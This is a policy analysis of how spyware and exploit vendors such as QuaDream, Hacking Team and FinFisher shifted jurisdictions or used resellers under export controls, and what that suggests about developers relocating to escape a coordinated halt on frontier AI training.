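# Relocation of spyware and exploit vendors under export controls, and the risk that AI training would move to escape a halt

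## What do controls on intrusion tools cover, and what would a training halt cover?

Intrusion tools are software or knowledge that companies sell for breaking into phones, computers and networks. Since December 2013 governments have restricted the trade in them with export licences, trade blacklists and financial sanctions, and some of the companies have moved staff, subsidiaries or sales to other states. Proposals to halt the training of the most capable AI models face the same problem, because if a group of states forbade it, developers might train elsewhere instead of stopping. The spyware trade offers some evidence on which is likelier, but a licence for a foreign sale is a different measure from a ban on an activity, so the comparison has to start from what each one restricts.

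### The trade in spyware and exploits

Spyware lets a customer covertly and remotely monitor a target's device or extract data from it. The best-known products are Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group, and Predator, from Intellexa, a group of companies based in several countries. Most customers are governments. *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them* (Roberts, Herr and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Atlantic Council think tank, reports that at least 80 of the world's 195 countries have bought spyware from commercial vendors, and that 14 of the 27 EU member states have bought from NSO Group alone. Supporters of these purchases cite spyware's use in police and intelligence work. The known victims of abuse are most often journalists, activists and opposition politicians.

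Nobody has a full count of the market. Roberts and colleagues assembled public records covering 1992 to 2023 on 435 entities in 42 countries, including 49 vendors and 20 suppliers, and they describe the result as a sample. They could not establish the market's annual revenue. Think tanks and newspapers repeat a figure of $12 billion, which comes from a 2019 newspaper article that gave no source.

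Spyware has to get past a device's defences. An exploit is code or a technique that uses a software flaw to gain access, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The maker can repair the flaw once it learns of it, so spyware vendors need a continuing supply of exploits. Some buy from outside researchers or from exploit brokers, companies that buy and resell exploits. Hacking Team, an Italian spyware vendor, bought a zero-day from Netragard, an American security-testing firm. The spyware and exploit trades overlap heavily. Google's researchers attributed to spyware vendors half of all the zero-day exploits they discovered in 2023, and 64 per cent of the zero-days they found in mobile and browser software.

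### The Wassenaar additions of December 2013

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996, is a non-binding agreement among 42 states on common export-control lists for arms and for dual-use items, which have both civil and military uses. In 2011, its lists had no entry for intrusion tools. That year, the press and human rights groups began to document sales of surveillance technology by North American and European companies to security agencies in countries such as Libya and Bahrain. Maurer and Diamond (2015) recount in *Data, Interrupted* that France and Britain, both under criticism for permitting such exports, each proposed an amendment. In December 2013, the members agreed to add "intrusion software" to the lists, along with systems that monitor traffic on large internet networks.

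The controls define intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to escape detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat the protective measures of a computer or phone. The software must also either extract or alter data, or change how a program normally runs so that the device carries out instructions from outside.

Oddly, the list does not control the software that meets this definition. It controls what surrounds it, in three entries:

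- systems for generating, commanding or delivering intrusion software;
- software for the same purposes;
- technology, in the sense of know-how, for developing intrusion software.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's entries on intrusion software cover the operator's console and the servers that send out the spyware, but not the code that ends up on the target's phone. John King, a British export-control official, gave the reasons in a set of slides for the Arrangement, *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017). Each instance of intrusion software is different, and if the software itself were listed, any infected device could become an export violation. For example, a journalist who flew abroad with a bugged phone would be exporting a controlled item. King's examples of controlled items were a commercial malware toolkit for police forces and penetration-testing software, which companies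 use to test their own defences. The entries do not cover malware samples, reports of flaws submitted for a reward, or open-source testing tools.

Exploit brokers have had a less certain legal position than spyware vendors because it is unclear how the controls apply to exploits. Many working exploits would meet the definition of intrusion software. In that case, the finished code is not on the control list, but the know-how for developing it may be. Maurer and Diamond read the amendments as not designed to regulate the sale of zero-days at all. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, see an implicit connection to vulnerabilities and exploits, which no one had regulated before.

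The Wassenaar Arrangement's controls bind no one until a state writes them into its own law. Each state has "sole responsibility" for deciding whether to permit or refuse a transfer, according to the Arrangement's *About Us* page, and no member can veto another's exports. Two companies with identical products in different member states can therefore receive opposite licensing decisions for the same customer.

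They can also face the rule at very different times. The EU applied the new entries from the start of 2015. The US Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015 and received almost 300 comments, many of them warning that the wording would catch ordinary security research. According to the department's account in the Federal Register, *Information Security Controls* (2021), the United States then went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members published narrower text, which exempted basic software updates and technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. The department issued its rule in October 2021 and then delayed it by 45 days. It took effect on 7 March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

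Under that rule, a licence exception lets exporters send the listed items to most destinations without applying for an individual licence. The exception excludes government customers in a long list of countries (including Israel and Cyprus, with narrow carve-outs for responding to attacks). It also does not apply where the exporter knows or has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system without the permission of its owner or operator. Spyware is used without that permission, so an American spyware vendor would need an individual licence for practically every foreign sale, while a security-testing firm would seldom need one.

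### Other instruments, and what each attaches to

To regulate an activity, a state needs some link to it, which lawyers call a connecting factor. The link can be the place where the activity happens, the nationality of the person, the owner of the firm, or the origin of the technology. The link a rule relies on largely determines whether a company can escape the rule by moving, and the instruments differ a good deal in which links they use.

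The EU dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, makes the Wassenaar entries law in every member state, but national authorities issue the individual licences, as EUR-Lex's official summary, *Dual use export controls*, explains. The regulation also covers brokering and technical assistance. Whether it applies depends mainly on place. In the text that EU Monitor reproduces, when the buyer's side holds the rights to an item, the exporter is the contracting party resident or established in the Union. A vendor that sets up abroad can put later sales beyond the regulation's reach, but it cannot simply take its listed software along, because sending that software electronically to a new company outside the Union is itself an export.

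Article 5 of the regulation also covers cyber-surveillance items that are not on the list. An exporter needs a licence if the authority has told it that the items may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights, and it must notify the authority if it is aware that they are intended for such use. Awareness means positive knowledge, not a mere possibility of misuse, under the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), although the exporter must take steps to find out. The duty to notify therefore depends heavily on what the vendor chooses to learn about its customer.

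**Israeli defence-export licensing.** Israel licenses sales of intrusion tools under its Defense Export Control Law, which refers to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists although Israel is not a member. Each licence is tied to the Israeli exporter and the foreign customer. The government can restrict sales without changing the list of controlled tools, as it did in November 2021 when it cut the number of countries to which Israeli cyber companies could export. It does not publish data on the sales it permits.

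The **US Entity List** is the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that may not receive US-controlled goods and technology without a licence. In November 2021 the department added NSO Group and Candiru, the first spyware vendors on the list, along with two suppliers. It added four companies of the Intellexa group in July 2023. The restrictions depend on the firm's name and the American origin of what it wants to buy. A listed vendor can still sell spyware to any buyer its own government allows, but it loses easy access to American inputs in every country, so relocating does not help unless the firm also changes its identity or hides behind an intermediary.

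**US sanctions designations and visa restrictions.** A Treasury designation freezes a party's assets and bars US persons from dealing with it. In March 2024 the Treasury designated five companies in the Intellexa group and two people, including the group's founder, Tal Dilian. A person's designation still applies if they move to another firm. Also in 2024, the State Department adopted a policy of restricting visas for people involved in developing or selling spyware and for their immediate families. By September 2024 it had applied the policy to thirteen people, whom it did not name. Both measures can affect someone who has never been to the United States, but they have the most effect on people who want to bank, invest or travel there.

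Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to develop principles on commercial intrusion tools with other governments, companies and civil-society groups. The process is voluntary and places no legal controls on any product or activity. Roberts and colleagues judged the results of its first months ambiguous.

A US executive order of March 2023 forbids federal agencies to make operational use of commercial spyware that poses a significant risk to national security. Because the order regulates the customer rather than the vendor, a vendor cannot avoid it by moving.

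### Three kinds of destination

A vendor looking for a permissive state can move to one outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, a member state that does not enforce its own rules, or a member state whose government wants the vendor's business. Writers on this subject often describe relocation as a move out of the Wassenaar area, and some of it may be. In 2015, Maurer and Diamond mistakenly took the Swiss office of Gamma, a British-German vendor, as a sign that firms might locate outside the signatory states, but Switzerland has belonged to the Arrangement since it began.

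Membership alone also tells one little about the law in force. Of the seven states that matter most here, only Greece is a participant.

| State | In Wassenaar? | Export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | Yes | EU regulation, Greek licences |
| Cyprus | No | EU regulation, Cypriot licences |
| Israel | No | National law that refers to the Wassenaar lists |
| Singapore | No | National controls that incorporate the lists |
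| United Arab Emirates | No | National schedule of goods that cites Wassenaar |
| North Macedonia | No | National law only |
| Saudi Arabia | No | National law only |

Cyprus's absence from the Wassenaar Arrangement is the most likely to mislead, because as an EU member it must apply the same control list as Germany and France, including the entries on intrusion tools. Israel and Singapore are also outside the Arrangement but adopted its lists by choice. The UAE has its own schedule, the *Cabinet Resolution of 2025 Regarding the Schedule of Goods Subject to Control* (2025), but this doesn't show how officials treat a vendor that sells to the country's own security services. The Arrangement's membership may change. Its participants were reviewing applications in December 2025, according to the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), and they next meet in December 2026.

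Weak enforcement is harder to establish than non-membership. Maurer and Diamond complained in 2015 that governments knew little about which companies exported what to whom, and nine years later Roberts and colleagues found that public data on the trade was still inconsistent and unreliable. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a vendor never sought a licence for a sale or a ministry quietly approved it.

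A European Parliament committee of inquiry, set up in 2022 to examine the use of Pegasus and similar spyware, concluded that the Greek government had facilitated the export of Predator, which the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese militia, went on to abuse. Greece was then a member of Wassenaar and subject to the EU regulation, so a wider membership would have made no difference to that export. More inspectors would have made little difference, because the obstacle to enforcement was the government's own policy.

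### What a coordinated halt would restrict

A coordinated halt is an agreement among several states to stop specified frontier training, either immediately or when a stated danger sign appears. Frontier training means training the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, including later reinforcement learning, in which a developer improves an existing model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Current proposals differ on what should trigger a halt and on many other points.

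A training halt could be triggered by a model's skill at computer intrusion, the capability that spyware vendors sell. Suppose that ten states agree to test for it. An appointed body gives each new model an up-to-date phone operating system and checks whether the model can find an unknown flaw in it and build a working exploit without human help. Once any model passes, developers in all ten states must stop every training run above a stated amount of compute (the computing work that a run uses) until the ten governments agree on safeguards.

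Even this simple version leaves open the connecting factor, the link to the ten states that brings training under the rule. If the rule applies based on where the data centre is, it stops only computing in those ten states, and a developer could rent machines in an eleventh. A rule based on the developer's nationality or ownership would also cover the rented machines, but not a foreign competitor. A rule based on the origin of the chips could reach the competitor as well, much as the Entity List reaches a foreign vendor through its American suppliers.

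Some legal controls on chips already exist. The EU control list that takes effect on 20 November 2026 covers chips with a "total processing performance", a measure of peak computing power, of at least 6,000, and certain data-centre chips from 1,600 upwards. The list controls the export of these chips from the EU but does not restrict what anyone computes on chips already in place. These controls are therefore not a training halt, though a halt could make use of them.

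The history of these controls also bears on the politics of an agreement to halt training. Wassenaar members change the common lists by consensus, so any member can block a change, and the European Commission has cited reports that Russia did so for emerging technologies. The EU states then made commitments of their own and in 2025 began to add entries outside the consensus, as the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* describes. Willing states can thus go ahead without an unwilling one, but companies could still move there.

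The three kinds of destination apply to a training halt with little change. A developer might move to a state that never joined the halt, a party that cannot tell what its data centres are running, or a party that signed but privately prefers to host the developer.

An export control restricts sales across a border. An Italian vendor whose government refuses it a licence for Sudan may still write spyware in Italy, sell it to the Italian police, and export it wherever the government approves. A training halt would forbid the work itself, whoever the customer, so a developer could not lawfully continue it at home. The developer would therefore have more reason to leave than most spyware vendors have had, although it would have to move much more than a team of programmers and their code.

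Relocation could also do more damage to a halt than to a licensing regime. A licensing regime that loses a fifth of its vendors to permissive states may still protect many people from surveillance, but a single large training run that escapes a halt may produce what the halt was meant to prevent, a model more dangerous than any that existed when the halt began.

For both spyware and AI training, the question is whether a restriction would stop the activity or move it elsewhere. A company that moves to Cyprus a year after a new control may have gone there for tax reasons, for investors or to be near a customer, and a company that disappears from Milan may have closed or may be trading under another name. The dates of a control and a departure do not show why a company moved or whether it closed. The same caution applies to a data centre that opens abroad.

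## How do vendors change jurisdiction, and how common is it?

Spyware vendors relocate in five main ways. A vendor can move its headquarters, open a sales subsidiary abroad or sell through a reseller. Its staff can leave and found a new firm elsewhere. The vendor can also change its name or transfer its assets to another company. These changes affect different connecting factors, the links that give a state legal power over a sale, though a name change affects none of them.

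### One sale in five forms

Suppose an invented vendor, Alder, has its office, owners and programmers in one country, its home state. Alder wants to sell phone spyware to the interior ministry of another country, but the home state refuses the export licence. A third country, the host state, would allow the sale. The programmers are citizens of the home state and use some American software covered by US export controls.

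If Alder moves its headquarters to the host state, the company that signs the contract is no longer established in the home state, so a rule that applies only to exporters established there no longer covers it. As long as the programmers stay behind, every version of the spyware they send to the new headquarters is an export from the home state and needs a licence. If they move too, taking the existing code with them is itself an export, but the home state can no longer regulate their future work on the basis of where it is done. They remain citizens of the home state, so its law can still cover that work if it regulates what citizens do abroad. American controls on the software they use can also still apply in the host state.

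Alder could instead stay at home and open a sales subsidiary in the host state. The contracting party is then foreign, but Alder still owns it, and the home state can impose duties on Alder as the owner if its law provides for that. The spyware also has to cross the border to get from the programmers to the subsidiary. Roberts and colleagues define a subsidiary as a legally separate company of which the parent owns more than half, whereas a branch is an extension of the parent. A contract that a branch signs is Alder's own, so opening a branch removes very little from the home state's jurisdiction.

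A sale through an independent reseller also removes the ownership link. A company in the host state buys the spyware from Alder and sells it to the ministry. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026), an Atlantic Council study of intermediaries, distinguishes resellers from brokers. A reseller acquires the rights to a finished product and often adds training or technical support, while a broker usually passes on a single component, such as an exploit. The study adds that some vendors own their resellers, and such a reseller is legally much the same as a sales subsidiary. With an independent reseller, the home state still controls the delivery from Alder to the reseller, but it controls the onward sale to the ministry only if it attached conditions to the licence and somebody checks that they are met.

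Two of Alder's programmers might also resign, move to the host state and found a company that writes new spyware for the ministry. This removes the most links to the home state, because the new company has its own seat, owners and name, and if the code is really new, it does not originate there. The founders keep their citizenship, and any sanctions designation or visa restriction against them personally still applies. The Wassenaar lists include know-how for developing intrusion software, but a licensing office is unlikely to be able to check what a programmer remembers.

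Finally, Alder might rename itself. Its location and owners would be the same, and it would still have no licence. A new name can only mislead people who search by name, such as a bank employee checking a blacklist. Transferring its assets to a new company would do more, because a measure against Alder does not automatically name the company that takes over its business. But the successor would still need the same export licence.

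In most of these cases, the home state can still forbid the sale as long as the programmers work there. But a vendor may gain by moving to a state with similar laws if the authorities there do not enforce them. According to ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, the EU had extensive laws on spyware, but the Cypriot authorities appeared unwilling to enforce them.

### QuaDream and InReach

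QuaDream, an Israeli vendor, sold spyware called Reign, which reportedly could infect a phone without any action by its owner. The company had no website and reportedly told its employees not to name their employer on social media. Much of what is public about its sales arrangements comes from its dispute over money with InReach, a Cypriot company. Citizen Lab, at the University of Toronto, obtained the court file from Limassol for *Sweet QuaDreams* (2023).

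According to the file, QuaDream and InReach signed a "Consortium Agreement" on 5 July 2017, and InReach registered in Cyprus that September. QuaDream told the court that it had taken the initiative, and that InReach's sole purpose was to promote QuaDream's products outside Israel. QuaDream was to receive 92 per cent of the revenue from sales of its products, and InReach the rest. Citizen Lab cautions that InReach was not necessarily QuaDream's only or main distributor.

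InReach's sole owner was another Cypriot company, whose sole shareholder was an Israeli businessman living in the United States, so InReach was formally a reseller and not a subsidiary of QuaDream. A firm that provides nominee services filled the posts of director and secretary. QuaDream still had control over InReach's finances, much as a parent company would, through one of its own shareholders, who worked as InReach's finance manager and had signing rights over the bank account that customers paid into. The arrangement put a Cypriot company between QuaDream and its customers, but QuaDream remained an Israeli company, and anything it delivered from Israel was still an Israeli export.

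The arrangement failed within three years. QuaDream alleged that InReach had stopped handing over the 92 per cent, starting with an invoice of June 2019. It also alleged that InReach had dismissed the finance manager in April 2020 so it could divert customers' payments to a secret Swiss account. In May 2020, QuaDream asked the court to freeze InReach's assets ahead of possible arbitration in Amsterdam, and the court agreed. The sum at stake was $6,079,814, which implies sales of about $6.6 million if it was the 92 per cent share, as Citizen Lab presumes. Roberts and colleagues describe the two companies as in a court case against one another, but the claims that Citizen Lab sets out are all QuaDream's. Those claims show that a vendor using a reseller it does not own risks the reseller keeping the money.

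It is less clear whether the companies designed the arrangement to evade export controls. Citizen Lab says only that it "may have been" a way to do so. Its most suggestive evidence is a July 2017 Facebook post in which the future finance manager asked for an expert on "indirect" exporting. Someone might ask that to evade licensing or to find out which licence to apply for. Citizen Lab does not report that Israel had refused QuaDream a licence.

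Later accounts are more definite. The 2026 study by Roberts and colleagues states that QuaDream established InReach as its own reseller to bypass the EU's dual-use controls. *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation*, a news report by Panagiotopoulos (2026), repeats the claim. It is hard to reconcile with the law. EU export rules do not apply to a direct sale from Israel to Ghana, one of QuaDream's reported customers, because it is not an export from the EU, but they do require a Cypriot company to get a licence to export spyware there. If anything, selling through InReach made EU law apply to sales it would not otherwise have covered.

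Evasion of Israeli controls would be a more plausible explanation. An Israeli official might have worried less about a delivery to Cyprus than about one to the final customer, and Cyprus might then have allowed the onward sale. No public evidence establishes that this happened. The reason could also have been commercial, since a company inside the EU may find it easier to sell to European governments. Citizen Lab found signs of QuaDream systems operating from ten countries, including Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Romania, but did not connect them to InReach.

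### Resellers and chains of resellers

Resellers are hard to study because vendors value them largely for their discretion. The 2026 study draws on two expert roundtables and separate interviews, all held in the autumn and early winter of 2025. The participants, all anonymous, included exploit brokers, security researchers and senior staff of hacking companies in the United States and Europe. Outsiders can't check what they said, but there is little other evidence apart from leaked files and occasional government disclosures.

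The largest known group of spyware resellers is in Mexico. *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025), the second edition of the Atlantic Council's dataset on the spyware market, identifies ten companies there that resold or brokered spyware. Leaked files and documents released by later Mexican administrations show that NSO Group's Pegasus reached Mexican government buyers through such companies. Some of the contracts appear to have been deliberately misleading about what the government was buying and about NSO's part in the sale. The network dates back to at least 2011, two years before the Wassenaar members added intrusion tools to their control lists, so it cannot have begun as a response to that control. The resellers, based in the customer's country, gave NSO a local seller and hid its name, but they did not change Israel's power over NSO's exports.

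In 2018, Bangladesh got around its own ban on direct trade with Israel by buying Israeli-made surveillance technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand. In 2021, it bought surveillance technology from Toru Group, a Swiss company operating from the British Virgin Islands, which had bought it from Passitora, a company in the Intellexa group. Roberts and colleagues present both purchases as sales that export controls or trade bans would otherwise have prevented, but they identify a specific ban only for the 2018 purchase.

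Other resellers were in the same jurisdiction as the vendor. By 2012, the Italian company RCS Lab was helping to sell Hacking Team's spyware to agencies in Bangladesh, Pakistan and Turkmenistan. Both companies were subject to the same Italian authorities, so RCS Lab could offer contacts and local knowledge but not a more permissive jurisdiction.

Intermediaries also make the tools more expensive. Participants in the roundtables said that each broker in a chain adds 10 to 15 per cent to the price of an exploit, so three brokers would raise it by 33 to 52 per cent. Resellers can mark up finished spyware too. A reseller called MATIC sold Pegasus to Poland's Central Anticorruption Bureau at a markup of nearly $1.5 million. Roberts and colleagues argue that such markups put the best tools beyond the reach of smaller states and agencies. A control that pushed sales into longer chains could therefore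 reduce sales somewhat without stopping them, but nobody has measured this effect.

### What the Mythical Beasts datasets count

Individual cases show that vendors relocate in these ways, but not how often. The most complete public figures come from the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* datasets, which grew from 435 entities in 42 countries in the 2024 edition to 561 in 46 countries in the 2025 edition.

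Roberts and colleagues began with the vendors with the most public exposure, relying mainly on reports by Amnesty International, Citizen Lab, the Carnegie Endowment and the press. They then searched company registries and commercial databases for each vendor's subsidiaries, investors, suppliers and partners. They counted a company as a vendor if it advertised spyware, if journalists or researchers described it as selling spyware, or if court records or leaks showed that it did. They required at least two public sources for every entity. Government registries were the most useful source for names, directors and places of registration, while leaks helped most with partnerships.

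| Kind of entity | In the 2024 edition | Share that changed name | New in the 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors | 49 | 14.3% | 4 |
| Subsidiaries | 36 | None recorded | 7 |
| Partners, including resellers | 24 | 20.8% | 18 |
| Suppliers | 20 | 5% | 10 |
| Holding companies | 32 | 34.4% | 2 |
| Investors | 95 | 2.1% | 34 |
| Individuals | 179 | Not counted | 55 |

The totals are easy to misread. In the 2024 edition, 274 of the entities are individuals or investors. The 2025 edition added 130 entities, four of them vendors. Only 43 of the 130 were founded in 2024, and the researchers had missed many of the others in the earlier edition. The number of countries rose from 42 to 46, but a country can enter the dataset without a vendor moving there. Japan, for example, was added because a Japanese firm, Sompo Cyber Security, became a partner of the Israeli vendor Cognyte.

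The 2024 edition found individual vendors in between one and fourteen jurisdictions, but these counts don't show when or why the vendors went there. NSO Group had branches in the United States and Luxembourg and subsidiaries in Bulgaria and Cyprus. Paragon, another Israeli vendor, opened a subsidiary in the United States in 2022 as part of an effort to sell there. The United States seems an unlikely choice for a firm seeking lax rules, since by then it had already put two Israeli spyware vendors on the Entity List. A registry would still record Paragon's subsidiary in the same way as one opened to avoid a licence.

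Renaming is less common among vendors than the attention it receives would suggest. Only seven of the 49 vendors (14.3 per cent) changed their names. Candiru, an Israeli vendor founded in 2014, did so four times by 2020 without altering its corporate structure. These changes cannot have been a reaction to the US Commerce Department putting it on the Entity List in 2021, and they gave it no legal protection because the listing covered its other names as well. Equus Technologies, also Israeli, became MerlinX after Google publicly identified it in 2017 as the developer of a spyware family. It was losing customers, which was an obvious reason to change its name and had nothing to do with export licences. Holding companies changed their names more than twice as often as vendors, which makes ownership harder to trace but does not change the vendor's jurisdiction.

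Founders of vendors and suppliers were involved in 2.2 companies on average. This average counts every firm they started or joined, including those in the same country. Former NSO employees helped to found QuaDream and founded Interionet, which makes malware for internet routers, both in Israel. In India, a former employee of Appin Security Group founded BellTroX. These founders stayed under the same national authorities. Roberts and colleagues note that founders in other start-up industries behave similarly.

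The 2024 edition identifies "strategic jurisdiction hopping" as one of six trends. It describes two cases, QuaDream and Intellexa, and one exception, Hacking Team, whose founders seem to have worked to keep the company Italian. It gives no count of relocations, and neither does the second edition, which reports that all six trends held relatively constant through 2024. This evidence shows that some vendors have built structures across borders, but not what share of them did so or whether that share is rising.

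The way the researchers built the dataset adds uncertainty, and the errors don't all run in the same direction. They started from the most exposed vendors, which favours firms that journalists were already investigating. Early versions were even more heavily Israeli, because the best-known vendors were Israeli. Registries in Israel, India, the British Virgin Islands, the United Arab Emirates and Mexico disclose little or nothing. Graham and colleagues think such places probably attract companies that want to avoid scrutiny, in which case the dataset would miss many of the moves that matter most. But where they found no sign that an entity had closed, they recorded it as active in 2024, so some dormant companies probably count as survivors. The second edition also redefined the "partner" category, and it says a wider search may explain the rise in resellers.

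Even complete company records would not show whether a vendor opened a foreign company for access to the EU market, for tax reasons or for looser laws. Licence applications and refusals would help, because they would show whether the vendor's own government had first refused a sale. But Israel, which has the largest group of companies in the dataset, does not publish them.

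## What did vendors in Europe do as controls tightened?

Vendors' reasons for moving rarely become public, and neither do the licence refusals that might explain them. Europe is a partial exception because a hacker released an Italian vendor's internal email, German prosecutors investigated a Munich firm for almost four years, and leaked files from Cypriot accountants show how the Intellexa group set up its companies. The Wassenaar Arrangement adopted the main control in December 2013 and the EU began to apply it on 1 January 2015, so European vendors had a year's warning.

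### Hacking Team

Hacking Team, a company in Milan, sold spyware to governments, including those of Ethiopia, Sudan and Bahrain. In July 2015 a hacker took about 400 gigabytes of its data, and WikiLeaks posted more than a million of its emails. Some were about a plan to sell the company to Saudi buyers, which CIO reported in *Saudi Arabia came close to buying Hacking Team* (2015).

The talks with the prospective buyer, Safinvest, began to look serious in late 2013. Safinvest was the investment company of Wafic Said, a Syrian-born businessman close to the Saudi royal family. On 14 January 2014, weeks after the Wassenaar decision, Hacking Team's chief executive, David Vincenzetti, wrote to a business adviser that the new company "should be away from countries adhering to the new, forthcoming export regulations", in a country that would not impair the export of his technology. He included a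 link to the list of Wassenaar participants so that they could avoid those countries. On 10 February a Safinvest manager set out terms. The price was 37 million euros, and a joint venture in the client's country would carry out a new project with locally trained staff.

The email is direct evidence of motive, which is scarce in this field. From January 2015, sending the spyware from Milan to a company outside the EU would need a licence under the new entries. The email was sent a year earlier, when no licence was needed, so a quick sale could have put the code abroad before the control applied.

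It is less clear how much of the company would have left Italy. The terms that CIO describes cover ownership, a new company and a joint venture, but not whether the engineers in Milan would have moved or stayed subject to Italian licensing. The new rules explain where Vincenzetti wanted to put the company, but not why the Saudi side wanted to buy it. Saudi agencies had bought Hacking Team's spyware since 2010, according to leaked documents described in VICE's *Hacking Team Is Still Alive Thanks to a Mysterious Investor*, and a government that depends on a supplier may want to own it.

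The deal collapsed in early 2014, after its supporter Prince Bandar bin Sultan lost his post as head of Saudi intelligence. In April Vincenzetti sent colleagues an article about the prince's removal to further explain why the deal had failed. Hacking Team's spokesman later said the talks had never been close to completion. Export law played no part in the collapse. CIO found no evidence that the Italian government took any step to prevent the sale, although a company owned by the Lombardy region held shares in the firm. Marco Lillo, the journalist who first reported the emails, called it a paradox that Hacking Team could not sell Saudi Arabia its software but could sell it the entire company. Export licensing applies to goods and know-how that cross a border, so it does not cover a change of shareholder.

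Italy used its licensing powers erratically. Paganini (2016), in *Italian Government revoked Hacking Team's global export license*, cites a source close to the company who described a first restriction between October 2014 and April 2015. The authorities then granted the company a global authorisation, valid until April 2018, that let it export without seeking approval for each sale. At the end of March 2016 the economics ministry revoked the authorisation with immediate effect. Hacking Team could still sell freely inside the EU but needed permission for each sale outside it. The newspaper *Il Fatto Quotidiano* attributed the decision partly to Italy's dispute with Egypt over the murder of Giulio Regeni, an Italian student.

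The company stayed in Milan throughout. It had 45 employees at the time of the hack, fell to 26, and had recovered to 31 by September 2017. VICE reports a loss of about $1 million in 2015 and a profit of about $600,000 in 2016, the year Italy withdrew the global licence. The hack and the licensing decision came within nine months of each other, so these figures cannot separate their effects.

VICE credits the recovery in part to a new investor. By the end of 2016 Tablem Limited, a Cypriot company, held 20 per cent of the shares, and Vincenzetti held the rest. Tablem's director appears to be Saudi, and the lawyer who represented him at a shareholders' meeting has the same name as one who regularly acts for the Saudi government. A former employee said the money came from that government. Vincenzetti said he did not know the director's role in Saudi Arabia. After Tablem's investment, the exporter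 was still an Italian company and still needed Italian licences.

In 2019 another Italian firm took over Hacking Team, which continued as Memento Labs and was still selling spyware to governments in 2025. EDRi's *Predatorgate*, a commentary from a European network of digital-rights groups, counts Hacking Team as effectively shut down by civil-society campaigning, but that is true only of the name. The 2024 edition of *Mythical Beasts* describes Hacking Team as an exception to jurisdiction hopping. The outcome fits that description, but the email of January 2014 does not, since the chief executive was then looking for a way out.

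### FinFisher

FinFisher, a Munich company, made the spyware FinSpy, which Gamma, the British-German vendor, had first marketed. After 1 January 2015, FinFisher could still supply customers in the EU without an export licence, and a general EU licence covered exports to a few other countries, such as the United States, Japan and Switzerland. It needed individual permission from the German authorities to export anywhere else.

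German officials seem not to have given FinFisher permission to export its spyware. *Illegal Spyware Exports*, by the German civil-liberties organisation GFF, cites the federal government's answers to parliamentary questions. As of 19 June 2019, Germany had issued no export permits for intrusion software since it began requiring them. The answers do not show how often FinFisher applied, so officials may have refused it or it may never have applied.

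Munich prosecutors believe that FinFisher evaded the export controls. Their May 2023 statement, quoted in WorldECR's *Four indicted in Germany for violating export controls on surveillance software* (2023), describes the licence requirement as "an existential threat to the FinFisher Group". According to the prosecutors, the managers used a network of companies in several countries to make continued sales outside the EU look lawful, and routed the paperwork through a company in Bulgaria for customers in states that the general licence did not cover.

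The contract at the centre of the case dates from the end of January 2015, less than a month after the control took effect. It was worth 5.04 million euros and covered software, hardware, training and technical support for Turkey. According to the prosecutors, the customer was the Turkish intelligence service, MIT, but the contract named the buyer as a "General Directorate for Customs Control" in Ankara, which did not exist. It named the seller as the Bulgarian company, which the prosecutors call only "R." They say the business was controlled from Munich throughout.

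If that is right, FinFisher changed the seller's name on paper and moved very little else. It did not come under a more lenient law, because Bulgaria is in the EU and had to apply the same control list. According to the news site The Local, the prosecutors said that neither the German nor the Bulgarian authorities issued a licence for the export. The Bulgarian company was useful for hiding the sale. A German official checking FinFisher's contracts would have found no sale to Turkey, and anyone checking the Bulgarian company's contracts would have found a customs agency as the customer.

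There is also technical evidence from outside the company. In the summer of 2017, FinSpy turned up on a website that imitated a Turkish opposition site, disguised as an app for protesters. Analysts concluded that this version dated from after the licence requirement, which mattered because FinFisher could have sold an older version before 2015 without breaking the new rule. GFF puts the probable date of export between October 2016 and June 2017, well after the contract, which would be consistent with a later delivery under it.

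Legal action against FinFisher was slow. GFF, Reporters Without Borders, the news site netzpolitik.org and the human-rights organisation ECCHR filed a criminal complaint in July 2019. *German Made State Malware Company FinFisher Raided*, by netzpolitik.org's reporter Meister, describes investigators' searches of premises in Munich and Romania in October 2020. *Germany* (2023), a note on the case by the law firm Duane Morris, says the inquiry also drew on cooperation with Sweden, Cyprus, Malaysia and Bulgaria. By March 2022 prosecutors had seized the group's bank accounts. FinFisher filed for insolvency and stopped trading, seven years after the control began.

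In May 2023 the prosecutors charged four former managers with deliberately breaching the licensing rules. After a Greek court's spyware verdict in February 2026, EDRi wrote that FinFisher's closure had not led to any criminal conviction of its executives. The account of the Bulgarian sale therefore remains an accusation, though a detailed one backed by access to company records. It is also the clearest evidence in Europe that the 2015 control caused a vendor to change how it sold, because the contract came weeks after the control and the prosecutors give the control as the reason.

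FinFisher's managers could face charges in Munich partly because they had stayed there. German prosecutors would have had much less power over a firm that had moved its managers, programmers and bank accounts abroad.

### Amesys and Nexa

In 2011 journalists revealed that the French company Amesys had supplied Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya with a system for monitoring internet traffic. The system did not break into phones, so it belongs with the network-monitoring equipment that the Wassenaar members added to their control list alongside intrusion tools in 2013.

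Former Amesys managers had already taken over the business around 2012 and continued it through two companies, Nexa Technologies in France and Advanced Middle East Systems in Dubai. The French press later reported that the Dubai company had sold a successor system to Egypt in 2014. The Wassenaar decision came too late to be the reason for setting up in Dubai, though the company there may have become more useful once exports from France needed a licence. The Libyan scandal is a likelier reason for the new names, and Dubai would also have appealed to anyone with customers in the Gulf. Unlike Vincenzetti's email, the order of events doesn't show which reason mattered.

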